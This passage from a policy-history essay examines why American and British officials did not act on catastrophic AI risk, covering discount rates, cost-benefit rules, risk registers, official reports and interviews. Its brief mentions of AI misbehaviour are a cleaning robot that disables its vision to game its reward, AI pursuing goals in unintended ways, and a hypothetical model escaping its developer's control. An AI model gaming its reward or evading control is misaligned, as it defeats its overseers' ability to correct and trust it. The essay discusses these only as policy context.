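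HM Treasury also says the Green Book does not set the government's objectives. Appraisal starts after someone has decided there is a reason to act. Officials applying the guidance could have rejected a proposal to license AI developers, but the guidance cannot explain why ministers did not ask for one.

### The 2026 review of the discount rate

In December 2025 the Treasury appointed two economists, Mark Freeman of the University of York and Ben Groom of the University of Exeter, to review the discount rate. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), they recommended a standard rate of 3 percent and a different way of thinking about disasters. They judged that the old value of L overstated the risk of complete societal collapse.

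Their calculation begins with the rate for a benefit that is certain to arrive. They assumed slower growth than the Treasury had, and subtracted half a percentage point for rare disasters:

*0.5% + (1.25 × 1.5%) − 0.5% = 1.875%*

They rounded this up to 2 percent after comparing it with government bond yields, a survey, and practice abroad. The new disaster term has the opposite sign to the old L, because the government has more reason to invest for the future if it might be much poorer than the present.

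Freeman and Groom then added 1 percentage point for the average public project. They still called this term L but gave it a new justification. Most public projects bring the most benefit in good times, when people need it least. A railway, for instance, earns more when a growing economy fills its trains. Pandemic preparedness brings the most benefit when society is in trouble. For "social insurance" projects like this, they recommended subtracting half a point instead of adding a whole one, which gives a rate of 1.5 percent.

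A measure that would avoid £1 billion of economic losses in 30 years is worth £356 million today at the old discount rate of 3.5 percent, £412 million at 3 percent and £640 million at 1.5 percent. A department could use the lowest rate only in exceptional cases and with the Treasury's consent. Freeman and Groom give pandemics, war and large terrorist attacks as examples, and the same logic would apply to a measure that limited the damage from an AI catastrophe.

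The Treasury announced a change to the rate on 7 September 2026, according to a question in UK Parliament's *Chagos Islands* (2026) about how the change affected the cost of a treaty. The new headline rate is 3 percent. The University of York (2026) reported that ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and promised to look at the rate again every five years.

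This history gives modest support to the view that rules mattered. For more than 20 years, British guidance treated catastrophe as a background risk, whether it came from pandemics, wars or AI. That looks like a technical simplification nobody had got round to fixing, rather than a way of protecting AI companies. But the simplification changed the result by at most a factor of two in this example, and it cannot account for a decade of neglect.

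### Circular A-4 and the American demand for numbers

The American counterpart for regulations is Circular A-4, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in September 2003. Agencies had to carry out a full analysis of any rule likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more in a year.

Agencies had to show results at two discount rates, 3 percent and 7 percent. The 3 percent rate came from the return on long-term government debt. The 7 percent rate came from the average pre-tax return on private capital, since a regulation might displace private investment. At 7 percent, a benefit 30 years away counts for 13 percent of its full value. Agencies could add a third, lower rate if a rule had important effects on later generations.

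The circular also required agencies to quantify effects and express them in money wherever possible. For rules with effects above $1 billion a year, it required a formal analysis of the uncertainties, with probabilities for the different outcomes. A licensing system for AI developers could easily have exceeded that threshold, and nobody had the data to calculate the probabilities.

The circular let agencies use expert judgement as well as data, and mentioned the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing one another's. It also let agencies present separate scenarios without probabilities when the science was too uncertain to supply any. Narayanan and Kapoor think these kinds of estimate are too unreliable to justify restrictions. An American official who insisted before 2023 on present evidence of harm was therefore applying a stricter standard than the government's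 own guidance required.

For benefits that an agency could not quantify at all, the circular recommended a break-even analysis.

### How Homeland Security used break-even analysis

The Department of Homeland Security relied on this method after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The department could usually estimate what a security rule would cost, but not how many attacks the rule would prevent.

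One example is the Western Hemisphere Travel Initiative, which required people to show a passport or similar document when they entered the United States by land from Canada or Mexico. Henry Willis and Tom LaTourrette of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, worked through the calculation in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling for Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2008). They took an estimate of expected yearly losses from terrorism from a model built by Risk Management Solutions, a firm that served insurers. Then they calculated what they called the critical risk reduction:

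*critical risk reduction = yearly cost of the rule ÷ expected yearly loss from terrorism*

Expected losses were between $2.7 billion and $5.2 billion a year, depending on the value placed on deaths and injuries. The rule would pay for itself if it cut those losses by 7 to 13 percent, which implies a yearly cost of about $360 million. If the true risk was half the model's estimate, the rule would have to cut losses by 14 to 26 percent to break even, and if it was double, by 3.5 to 6.6 percent.

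The calculation gave officials a figure to judge, a 7 percent cut in terrorism, but did not show that checking passports would achieve it. They decided that the rule was worth having, and the department issued the final version in April 2008 without an estimate of how many attacks it would stop.

Break-even analysis can also count against a policy. In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart applied similar reasoning to the entire increase in US homeland security spending since 2001. They concluded that, to justify its cost, the increase would have to stop 1,667 attacks a year on the scale of the failed 2010 Times Square car bombing, or more than four a day. The spending continued anyway, because the method constrains a decision only if officials are willing to let an implausible result deter them.

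Break-even analysis would have been harder for AI than for border crossings. The RAND researchers could start from an expected yearly loss because terrorism had a history and insurers had paid for models of it. For AI, an official could only have started from the size of the loss if a catastrophe happened. If an AI rule also cost $360 million a year, and the catastrophe would kill everyone in the United States, the rule would break even by lowering the yearly probability of catastrophe by about 1 in 13 million. Officials would have had to use their judgement to decide whether a particular rule would do that.

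The comparison with terrorism still weakens the claim that cost-benefit rules kept officials from acting. When the government badly wanted to prevent a type of disaster, its analysts found a procedure that let it act without knowing the benefits. That procedure was in the 2003 circular, where anyone could use it. AI had neither the political demand that followed the 2001 attacks nor a rule as simple to describe as "show a passport".

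### The 2023 revision and its withdrawal

OMB replaced the 2003 circular on 9 November 2023, ten days after President Biden's order on AI. The revision dropped the 7 percent discount rate and set a default of 2 percent, with lower rates for effects in the distant future. At 2 percent, a benefit 30 years away would count for 55 percent of its full value.

The revised circular's most useful change for catastrophes was to give agencies more room to account for risk aversion. Under the usual formula, a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 trillion counts the same as a certain loss of $1 million. But most people would pay more than the expected loss to avoid a risk of ruin, which is why they buy insurance. The change would not have helped agencies estimate how much an AI rule reduced the risk.

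On 31 January 2025 President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the revision and bring back the 2003 version. The same order required agencies to identify ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they proposed a new one.

The new circular came too late to explain anything that happened before 2023, but its fate shows that a seemingly technical rule, such as a discount rate, can change with the party in power. That fits the ideological explanation. However, the Obama administration could have changed the 2003 rates and instead kept them for all eight years, and both parties worked with the same circular for most of the period in question.

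### The British national risk assessment

Appraisal begins once somebody has a proposal, but Britain also had a procedure for deciding which dangers deserved a plan. The National Security Risk Assessment is a classified ranking of emergencies that might strike the country. The National Risk Register, which the government first published in 2008, is its public version.

For each hazard, officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario, a severe but plausible version of what could happen, and score its likelihood and impact. In 2019 they shortened the period over which they judged likelihood from five years to two. The assessment reportedly left out anything with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000. The highest impact level began at about 1,000 deaths or £10 billion of economic damage.

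The two-year period was the biggest problem for AI. Suppose that in 2020 an official had believed that AI had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in each of the next two years, because the systems were still weak. As they improved, the yearly chance would rise to 1 in 10,000 for the following eight years and 1 in 1,000 for the 20 years after that. (These numbers are only for illustration.)

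| Period considered | Probability of catastrophe | Result with a cut-off of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1 in 500,000 | Left out |
| 5 years | 1 in 3,300 | Included, with a very low likelihood |
| 10 years | 1 in 1,200 | Included, with a very low likelihood |
| 30 years | 1 in 49 | Included, as a serious long-term risk |

Looking only two years ahead hides growing dangers much more than steady ones, and it works worst for a technology that gets more powerful every year. A volcanic eruption with a constant chance just under the cut-off would have only about a 1 in 6,700 chance of happening over 30 years, so leaving it out is a smaller mistake.

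The impact scale caused a different distortion because its highest score covered every event with more than 1,000 deaths. A heatwave with a 10 percent chance of killing 2,000 people would get the same impact score as a catastrophe with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all 67 million people in Britain. The heatwave would rank higher because it is more likely, even though its expected number of deaths is 200 and the catastrophe's is 6,700.

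Reasonable worst-case scenarios could also be wrong about dangers with plenty of precedent. The 2017 register's entry on emerging infectious diseases listed up to about 100 deaths from an outbreak. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in Britain. Officials had planned for a much deadlier influenza pandemic, so they knew a virus could kill on that scale, but they had judged a severe outbreak of a new disease implausible. For AI, they had no earlier catastrophes from which to estimate a plausible range.

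### The Lords report and the arrival of AI in the register

In December 2021, while Covid-19 was still spreading, a House of Lords committee criticised the system in *Preparing for Extreme Risks*. It thought the two-year horizon was too short and the method was biased against unlikely events with very severe effects. It also thought government spent too much effort reacting to emergencies and too little preventing them. It proposed an Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a government chief risk officer.

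When the government replied in March 2022, it was already reviewing its method with help from the Royal Academy of Engineering. It promised a wider resilience strategy but did not set up the proposed office. From the 2022 assessment onwards, officials again judged accidents and natural hazards over five years, but kept the two-year period for deliberate attacks. In the example above, that change alone would have brought AI into the assessment, though near the bottom of the likelihood scale.

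AI got its own entry in the public risk register in August 2023. The government listed it among "chronic" risks, which build up over a long time, alongside climate change and antibiotic resistance. Unlike the register's 89 acute risks, AI had no scores for likelihood or impact. The entry mentioned the opportunities first and pointed to the AI safety summit that Rishi Sunak had announced two months earlier. Ministers were therefore already paying attention to the danger from AI before the register listed it.

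A government could still act on a risk that was not in the register. Britain dealt with climate change mainly outside this system, through the Climate Change Act of 2008, which set legally binding emissions targets and required a separate assessment of climate risks every five years. The national risk assessment was a tool for emergency planners. Because AI was left out of it, no department had to prepare for an AI emergency, which was a real loss, but ministers could still fund research or propose a law.

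### What the rules ruled out

The reported cut-off is the nearest thing to a ban in these documents, since from 2019 to 2022 an official who thought that the danger lay more than two years off had no way to get it into the assessment. The appraisal guidance worked more like a set of hurdles, and their height depended on what the official wanted to do:

| What an official might have proposed in 2020 | Main obstacle in the written rules | Way through |
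|---|---|---|
| Fund AI safety research | In Britain, a business case with measurable objectives | A short case for a small programme, with the benefits described in words |
| Make developers report on their most advanced systems | In Britain, an impact assessment | Low costs, which in the United States could keep the rule under the $100 million line |
| License developers | Large, measurable costs against unknown benefits | Break-even analysis |
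| Put AI in the British risk assessment | The cut-off and the two-year period | None, if the danger lay further off |

Circular A-4 did not apply to research grants, so it does not excuse how little the American government spent on AI safety. The obstacles to licensing were more serious, and an agency would also have needed a law giving it power over AI developers.

Both countries also had rules that limited regulation regardless of its benefits. From 2011, a British department that imposed a new cost on business had to remove an equal cost elsewhere. The required saving rose to twice the new cost in 2013 and three times in 2016. In January 2017, President Trump told American agencies to identify two existing regulations to repeal for every new one, and to offset the costs of new rules with savings from old ones. An agency proposing an AI rule would have had to find those savings even if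 it had shown that the rule would save a million lives.

Conservative and Republican leaders adopted these limits because they thought there was too much regulation. In that sense the limits were ideological, and they had nothing to do with evidence. But Trump's order exempted rules that concerned national security, and a rule against an AI catastrophe might have qualified. President Biden revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2021, and his administration did not require anything of AI developers on safety for another 33 months.

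## The reasons American and British documents gave, 2014 to early 2023

American and British officials gave four kinds of reason for not acting on catastrophic AI risk: there was no good evidence for it, they had no suitable policy instrument, the danger was too far off, or regulation would harm innovation and competitiveness. Better evidence might have answered the first reason, and a workable instrument might have answered the second. Officials who thought the danger was decades away should have reconsidered when AI improved faster than expected. But an official whose real worry was losing business to other countries might not have responded to any of these developments.

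### The White House report of October 2016

In 2014 the Obama administration's writing on big data focused mainly on privacy and fairness. The administration addressed the possibility of losing control of AI in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 12 October 2016. The council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, described a scenario in which machines design ever more intelligent machines until people lose control of their future or go extinct. It concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

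Timing was the most explicit reason. The council agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI, meaning a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks, was at least decades away. AI100 (2016), a Stanford study panel whose work the council cited, had found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind".

The council's own evidence did not justify much confidence about when general AI would arrive. It cited a survey in which half of AI researchers thought human-level AI was at least 50 percent likely by 2040, then 24 years away. It noted that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead had rarely done better than coin flips. It also reported that recent progress had surprised experts. On one image recognition test, the best system's error rate fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015,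 below the human rate of 5 percent. If long-range forecasts are that poor, general AI might arrive much later or much sooner than the experts expected.

The danger being far in the future is also a weak reason to put off research. Researchers told the council that major advances in computer science had taken 15 years or more to get from the laboratory to industrial maturity. If safety methods take that long too, and the danger is 25 years away, work on them has to start within ten years.

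### "Almost exactly the same" policies

The council also made an argument that depended less on dates. It held that the right policies in the near to medium term were "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears were justified. It thought the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to address the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already caused, while funding research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

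This is an argument about the value of information. Let p be the probability that the fears are justified. Let U(a, J) be the value of policy a if they are, and U(a, N) its value if they are not. The value of finding out the truth before choosing a policy is

*p × max U(a, J) + (1 − p) × max U(a, N) − max [p × U(a, J) + (1 − p) × U(a, N)]*

The first two terms give the expected result for a government that learns the truth before choosing the best policy. The last term gives the result for a government that must choose without knowing. If the same policy is best whatever the truth is, the government will choose it either way and the two results are equal. Learning the truth then has no value, even if the danger is enormous.

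A made-up example shows when the argument stops working. The numbers measure how much better each policy is than doing nothing.

| Policy | Value if the fears are justified | Value if they are not |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| General safety programme | 20 | 5 |
| General programme plus a licence for powerful systems | 100 | −5 |

If only the first two policies exist, the general programme is best in both cases and the council is right. Now suppose somebody invents the licence, and the probability that the fears are justified is 5 percent. The general programme is still the better bet, with an expected value of 5.75 against 0.25 for adding the licence. But a government that could learn the truth first would use the licence only when it was needed, and could expect 9.75. Finding out is now worth 4, even though the licence is not yet worth adopting. (It becomes the better bet once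 the probability passes about 11 percent.)

The argument therefore holds only while no policy instrument is worth using if the fears are justified but not if they aren't. In 2016 that was close to true, since nobody had a tested way to license or limit the most powerful systems. In the example, at 5 percent, neither the licence nor a way to find out whether the fears are justified adds anything alone, but together they are worth 4. A government can therefore get stuck, because officials who separately appraised a research project on the danger and a project to design a licence could reasonably reject both.

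### Monitoring and research

The council's own recommendations fit poorly with the idea that the same policies would be best whatever the truth, because they called for warnings that would be needed only if the best policies could change. The council wanted a federal subcommittee to watch for milestones on the way to general AI and report regularly to senior officials. It also wanted the government to follow progress in other countries, and it asked companies to tell the government when milestones were likely to arrive soon.

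The National Science and Technology Council's recommendations make sense if it meant that the policies were the same for now, whether or not the fears were justified, and that officials should watch for that to change. Monitoring can be useful even if its warnings are imperfect. In the example above, suppose that monitoring would produce a warning in 80 percent of cases where the fears were justified and in 5 percent of cases where they were not. Monitoring would then be worth about 2.7, but only because the licence is available to use after a warning. The council never proposed anything for the government to do after a warning.

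The council's milestones were also hard to recognise. Researchers had suggested looking for success at broad, loosely defined tasks, such as a robot that could do all of a household's cleaning, for a single method that could replace several specialised ones, and for progress on "transfer learning", in which a system applies what it has learned to new tasks. One of the council's examples was a model that learned to translate English into Spanish and could then quickly learn to write poetry in Russian. In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, a single language model that could translate, answer questions and write verse after seeing a few examples. This looked a lot like progress towards the second and third milestones, but it did not lead to any American policy on catastrophic risk.

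The council's request to companies resembles the reporting duty that President Biden imposed in 2023, but the request was voluntary and did not define which systems it covered. A White House report therefore contained the basic idea of an important policy instrument seven years before Biden imposed it. The council also saw why a voluntary version might fail, warning that competition could make companies more secretive.

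Its advice on research weakens the claim that the right policies were the same whether or not the fears about AI were justified. The federal government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, and the council wanted a steady increase, especially for basic and long-term work. Jason Furman, the president's chief economic adviser, had told a workshop that his biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it. Faster progress is good for growth if the fears are unfounded, but it leaves less time to make AI safe if they are justified. The value of research funding, which the government was already providing, therefore depended on whether the fears were justified. Public money may have made little difference to the pace of progress, because the council expected private companies to be the main driver.

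The council recommended that AI and safety professionals work together to build a mature field of AI safety engineering. It addressed this recommendation to the professions and did not put an agency in charge or specify a budget.

The council did not object to precaution in general. It reported with approval that the Federal Aviation Administration had just allowed small commercial drones to fly, but only in daylight, below 400 feet, within sight of a licensed operator and away from people. The agency planned to relax these limits as data showed how to do so safely, so drone operators had to wait for the evidence. The agency could impose the limits because it already had authority over aircraft and could define a small drone precisely. This supports the claim that missing instruments mattered, although the danger from falling aircraft was also much easier to demonstrate than the danger from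 general AI.

### What companies and think tanks told the White House

While preparing the report, the White House asked the public for comments and received 161 responses, according to *Public Input and Next Steps on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Felten and Lyons, 2016). The council later described a "general consensus" among them that broad regulation of AI would be inadvisable at that time. It cited Felten and Lyons's announcement, which does not include a count of how many respondents held each view. Some responses came from AI risk advocates who wanted the government to fund safety research.

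The clearest demand for evidence came from the libertarian Niskanen Center. Hagemann (2016), in *Public Interest Comment*, wanted regulators to stay out unless a cost-benefit analysis of real harms and benefits showed a clear need for them. He also objected to alarming language about dangers nobody could quantify, citing the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, whose odds people can calculate, and uncertainty, whose odds they cannot. That distinction is a good reason not to present the danger as a known quantity, but it doesn't show that the danger is small. Hagemann nevertheless recommended "dismissive skepticism" towards doomsday scenarios.

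Hagemann thought AI's effect on employment was also difficult to measure, but in that case he asked for better ways to measure it and for help for workers who lost their jobs. He could have asked for better ways to estimate the probability of catastrophe too. He quoted the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, on the need to support AI safety research, but the government action he proposed next was consumer education.

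The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, dismissed the danger for another reason. It called fears of rogue AI hypothetical because they rested on the idea that machines could become sentient, which it thought was a misunderstanding of the technology. It did not ask for a number in the extract that MIRI collected. This was a poor account of the fears. The White House report quoted a technical paper on AI safety with the example of a cleaning robot whose designers reward it for an environment free of messes. The robot might disable its own vision so that it cannot find any. To do this, it needs a badly chosen goal but not consciousness. The Chamber did accept that people could use AI harmfully, by mistake or on purpose.

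Technology companies mostly asked the government to weigh the dangers against large benefits. The Office of Science and Technology Policy, which ran the consultation, published all the responses. In its response, the Internet Association, which represented almost 40 companies, including Google and Amazon, wanted any analysis of risk to rest on empirical research "to the fullest extent possible". It also cited an estimate that AI would add between $1.49 trillion and $2.95 trillion to the world economy over ten years. Facebook, which had commissioned the estimate, cited it too and asked for "light-touch" regulation. The estimate was a forecast based on the effects of broadband, mobile phones and industrial robots. The companies were therefore willing to extrapolate from other technologies to predict benefits, though they could fairly reply that those technologies had raised output, while no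 technology had caused human extinction.

Other responses are relevant to whether there was any policy instrument to use. The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton thought a complex regulatory system was not feasible, because even carefully designed rules might not keep up with AI. Microsoft wanted research into testing new systems in phases, as drug companies do in clinical trials, for safety-critical uses in areas like transport and medicine. It did not ask for a law requiring such tests.

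Ways to regulate AI had been proposed by 2016, when the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group that opposed regulation, listed the available proposals. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Thierer and Castillo, 2016) mentioned an Artificial Intelligence Development Act, a Federal Robotics Commission and a National Algorithmic Technology Safety Administration. Some of these proposals would have made developers submit their systems for safety certification.

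But these proposals were far from ready. Thierer and Castillo pointed out that AI has no clear boundary, and that voice recognition, fraud detection and medical diagnosis all use it. A law requiring certification for "AI" could therefore cover thousands of harmless products. This was an equally serious practical problem for an official who wanted to prevent a catastrophe. A better definition of AI would not have satisfied Thierer and Castillo, however, because their main objection was one of principle. They thought government should generally permit experiments with new technology by default and deal with problems later, unless someone could make a compelling case that an invention would bring serious harm.

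### The American budget memorandum of November 2020

On 17 November 2020, Russell Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget, signed M-21-06, the Trump administration's memorandum telling agencies how to regulate AI. The memorandum, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Vought, 2020), covered only "narrow" AI, meaning systems that learn to do specific tasks, so it gave agencies no instructions about general AI.

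Within that scope, Vought favoured evidence-based regulations that addressed "specific and identifiable risks". Agencies had to avoid a precautionary approach that held AI to "an impossibly high standard" and so kept society from enjoying AI's benefits. They also had to consider how any regulation would affect innovation and growth.

The warning against precaution became more nationalistic during 2020. In the draft quoted in January by Federal Times' *How the government wants agencies to regulate AI* (2020), the sentence ended by saying that society would lose the benefits of AI. By November, officials had added that a precautionary approach could undermine America's position as the global leader in AI innovation.

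Vought also applied different standards to benefits and risks. He wrote that companies would presumably not invest so much in AI unless it offered "significant economic potential". Investment is some evidence of expected profit. He did not make a similar presumption about danger, although the worries of many researchers are some evidence of it. In a template for agencies' plans, he asked them to list any rules that inhibited the development or sale of AI, but he included no heading for dangers that existing rules failed to cover. This supports the weak form of the ideological explanation, because the uneven standard was part of the official instructions.

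Yet the memorandum's technical appendix came close to the central concern of AI risk advocates. Vought warned that when people delegate decisions to AI, it may pursue the goals they give it in ways they did not intend. He suggested that agencies regulating high-risk uses consider backup systems and ways to control a system's capabilities when it fails. He also accepted that agencies should describe in words any benefit they could not quantify. Officials who understood this much could have asked what would happen if the systems became much more powerful, but the memorandum covered only narrow AI, so agencies did not have to.

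A lack of policy instruments was only a small part of the stated reasoning. Vought wrote that the right response to a risk depended on its nature and on "the tools available" to reduce it. He thought detailed rules on AI design would mostly be impractical because the technology changed so fast, and instead recommended flexible performance rules, pilot programmes, voluntary standards and, in some cases, no regulation.

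### British documents from 2016 to 2021

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), the British Parliament's first major report on the subject, on the same day that the White House report came out. The committee had heard the case for worrying about catastrophe. *Oral evidence* (2016), the record of one of its hearings, lists a joint written submission from four organisations concerned with existential risk, including Bostrom's institute at Oxford.

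Its acting chair, Tania Mathias, thought it was "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations" but vital to start examining the ethical and legal questions immediately. Business Insider's *The UK is totally unprepared for our robot future, MPs warn* quoted her explanation that AI systems still had narrow roles, such as recognising voices or playing Go. Her reasons were that the field was immature and more capable AI was still distant. She did not argue that regulation would drive companies abroad.

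HSF Kramer's *Back to the future* (2016) reported that the committee also proposed a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence to develop principles for governing the technology. The government replied in January 2017, according to UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry* (2016). It did not create the commission, although it later set up an advisory Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The commission would have cost little and required no proof of danger, so a government held back only by the difficulty of regulating AI could have accepted the proposal.

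In April 2018 a House of Lords committee on AI concluded that blanket regulation specific to AI would be inappropriate at that stage, and that existing regulators were best placed to judge what their own industries needed. The committee did worry that others could misuse well-meaning research, and it wanted funding bodies to make applicants show that they had thought about this. It also asked the Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law, to consider who should be liable when an AI system causes harm. These measures suited harms from particular products and projects, but leaving regulation to each industry's regulator made nobody responsible for a general system that might be dangerous in every industry.

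The National AI Strategy of September 2021 was very different in tone. Ministers wrote that they took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned" general AI, meaning general AI that pursues goals people do not share, and that concern about it was not confined to the fringes of the field. The government had accepted that a speculative risk deserved attention before anyone could demonstrate it, so none of the usual reasons for dismissing the danger applied.

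The commitments were much weaker than the language. The Office for AI, a small government unit, would coordinate work on assessing long-term risks, and officials would work with defence and security experts to find out what the public sector could do about catastrophic ones. Ministers still gave priority to the economic and social effects of existing systems, and their headline goal was to make Britain a "global AI superpower". One would expect this from officials who were worried but had no policy instrument, and also from officials who wanted to sound responsible without doing much.

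### The British proposals of 2022 and 2023

Ten months later, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022) stated the evidence norm almost in full. The department proposed to act where there was "clear evidence of real risk or missed opportunities". Regulators were to focus on high risks "rather than hypothetical or low risks".

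That phrase groups hypothetical risks with low ones, but a risk that has never happened can still be high. A regulator following this advice would have had trouble deciding how to classify a small chance of an enormous disaster. The department did acknowledge that Britain needed to prepare for future risks, and it wanted developers to have incentives to make their systems safe and robust.

Britain's explicit aim was growth. In *AI*, a statement to Parliament, the minister responsible, Dorries (2022), made a commitment to making Britain a place where AI companies could "innovate, grow, and flourish" central to the approach. The department expected to begin with principles that had no legal force, and asked regulators to try guidance or voluntary measures first.

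The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport also decided to regulate how people used AI rather than the technology itself. This had practical advantages, since the danger from an image classifier depends on whether it is used in a hospital or a photo album. But it ruled out rules on the technology itself, which a catastrophic risk might require, so the lack of such an instrument was partly a policy choice. If a model could help someone build a weapon, or escape its developer's control during testing, the danger would begin before any hospital or bank used it.

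The white paper of March 2023 kept most of this approach. Ministers proposed five principles for existing regulators and put off any new legal duty. They thought early rules for large general-purpose models would risk stifling innovation. But they also proposed a central team to monitor risks across the economy, and mentioned existential risk from general AI as one of the unlikely but severe dangers it might assess.

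Ministers asked the public whether measuring computing power could help govern these models. They were therefore considering a specific policy instrument months before the AI safety summit, though they had not yet decided to use it.

In the accompanying impact assessment, officials compared doing nothing with three alternatives: voluntary principles for existing regulators, a duty on those regulators to consider the principles with central support, and a new AI regulator enforcing new legal requirements. They preferred the second alternative, although the white paper delayed the duty. None of the options was a rule aimed only at the few most capable models, so the assessment could not show whether such a rule would be worth its cost.

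### The reasons compared

The table shows how prominent each reason was in the official and parliamentary documents. "Implied" means the document relied on the reason without stating it.

| Document | No evidence | No instrument | Too far off | Harm to innovation or competitiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House report, 2016 | Minor: called the risks speculative | Implied by the "almost exactly the same" argument | Main reason | Minor: avoid needless barriers to innovation |
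| Commons committee, 2016 | Not prominent | Partly: field too new for general rules | Partly: AI still had narrow roles | Not prominent |
| Lords committee, 2018 | Not prominent | Partly: relied on existing regulators | Implied by "at this stage" | Not prominent |
| M-21-06, 2020 | Strong: "specific and identifiable risks" | Minor: detailed rules impractical | Implied by the limit to narrow AI | Main reason |
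| National AI Strategy, 2021 | Not given | Implied by plans to find out what government could do | Partly: existing systems came first | Implied by the goal of becoming an AI superpower |
| British regulation paper, 2022 | Strong: "clear evidence of real risk" | Not given | Not given | Main reason |
| British white paper, 2023 | Partly: preferred to monitor first | Partly: asked whether measuring computing power would help | Not given | Main reason |

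M-21-06 in 2020 and the 2022 paper made the strongest demands for evidence and also put the most weight on innovation. The ideological explanation predicts this, but it may also reflect the documents' purposes. These two were instructions or proposals for regulators, who have to justify the burdens they impose, while the 2016 report and the 2021 strategy covered the government's whole approach to AI.

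A stated reason may also not be the real one. Several departments usually have to agree on the wording of such documents, which favours reasons that none of them will dispute. Few ministers would want to admit in print that they were worried but had no idea what to do, so officials may have felt the lack of a policy instrument much more often than they wrote about it. They might equally have feared offending technology companies and left that out.

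Changes in the stated reasons are a little more informative than the reasons themselves. Between September 2021 and July 2022, the British government went from taking the danger of non-aligned AI seriously to asking regulators to give high risks priority over hypothetical ones. The same minister ran the department both times, and no discovery between those dates had shown the danger to be smaller. Either the 2021 commitment had never much influenced the people writing regulatory policy, or they thought long-term risk was someone else's responsibility.

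## Testimony: what officials and AI risk advocates said at the time

Officials may speak more frankly in anonymous interviews than in published documents. In two small sets of interviews from 2020 or earlier, officials discussing catastrophic risk complained mostly about short-term thinking, budgets and rival countries, and many expected governments to act only after a disaster. Advocates of government action on AI proposed research topics and a few inexpensive ways to gather information, but they agreed on little else.

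### Interviews with 16 people in technology policy

Nathan and Hyams found their 16 interviewees first through trusted contacts and organisations they could approach directly, then through referrals from those people. The interviewees included civil servants from the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, and people from companies and civil society groups. Some did not work directly on catastrophic threats.

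The interviews took place from late 2019 through 2020 and lasted between 30 and 80 minutes. Nathan and Hyams asked about the dangers of technology over the next 50 to 100 years, how well governments were dealing with them, and what prevented governments from doing better. They started without a hypothesis, labelled passages in the transcripts, and merged the labels until four themes remained: scepticism, realism, influence, and governance outside government.

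The scepticism was about governments, not the risks. One person who wrote AI policy did not know what the response to a big international crisis involving AI would be. Several interviewees thought better systems would come only after a disaster. One of them, an epidemiologist who advised governments, said in late 2019 that the United States had changed how it thought about threats only after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and feared the world would treat pandemics the same way.

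This is the most extreme form of the evidence norm, in which only the disaster itself counts as proof. But the epidemiologist expected governments to wait even though epidemics had plenty of precedent in 2019. If past outbreaks could not persuade governments to prepare, a laboratory demonstration of a dangerous AI system might not have done so either. Nathan and Hyams draw a similar lesson from climate change, where senior decision-makers have long accepted the science without acting decisively on it.

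Interviewees gave more ordinary explanations for the waiting. The epidemiologist said public health agencies struggled to get steady funding because emergencies looked like unpredictable events outside their normal work. An international civil servant said staff at the World Bank and the World Health Organization had no incentive to look at risk, and were too busy with instructions from member states, the 24-hour news cycle and rival agencies that might get a bigger budget. A former government researcher compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs, who can't think about much except the next thing.

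Lack of time does not fit neatly into either explanation of the inaction on AI, because a busy legislator can neglect a risk without demanding evidence, looking for a policy instrument or favouring an industry. But it does make a ready-made instrument more valuable. One interviewee persuaded a senior aide to a member of Congress that certain catastrophic risks deserved more attention, then helped the aide make a small change to the wording of a directive, so that a significant amount of money would go to relevant research on ethics. According to the interviewee, the member did not really care about the issues or understand them. Nobody had to prove the danger or change the member's beliefs, because the request was small and already written.

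### Language, competition and hidden choices

Some obstacles were matters of vocabulary. The UN health specialist who described treasuries asking about the return on preparedness spending said that budget officials had no standard definition of "preparedness". The health ministry and the treasury used different professional languages. The phrase "global catastrophic risk" also caused trouble. One interviewee said that it "scares" senior leaders and suggested "tail end risk mitigation" instead. Another, who had left the civil service for a nonprofit, hoped that in three to five years they could use the phrase with a four-star general without looking like "a doomsday prepper".

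If officials would listen once the wording changed, their resistance was probably not very deep. But a phrase that works by making the danger sound ordinary may also lead to an ordinary response. A budget for tail-end risk mitigation could easily be spent on cyber-security or flood planning without anyone having to discuss the loss of human control over AI.

Competition was a harder obstacle. The director of another nonprofit said that a country that regulated alone might encourage businesses to move elsewhere. An interviewee who handled government relations for a private company thought that effective rules would have to come from the most powerful actors, and that geopolitics at the time made this unlikely. Nathan and Hyams named economic and strategic competition as the two society-wide obstacles, and listed no opportunities for progress on either. They were more hopeful about short-term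 incentives, poor language and neglect, which people inside institutions could address. In their view, institutions often overlooked catastrophic risks almost by accident.

An interviewee at the European Commission said that "foresight" exercises, which explore possible futures, could reveal the values built into technical staff's methods, and that once senior politicians could see those values, they recognised the decision as theirs to make. This suggests how ideology could work unnoticed. A rule about how much evidence is enough may look technical, but it also settles how much danger the public should accept while the evidence comes in. An official could apply such a rule in good faith for years without asking who had chosen it, which is close to the weak form of the ideological explanation.

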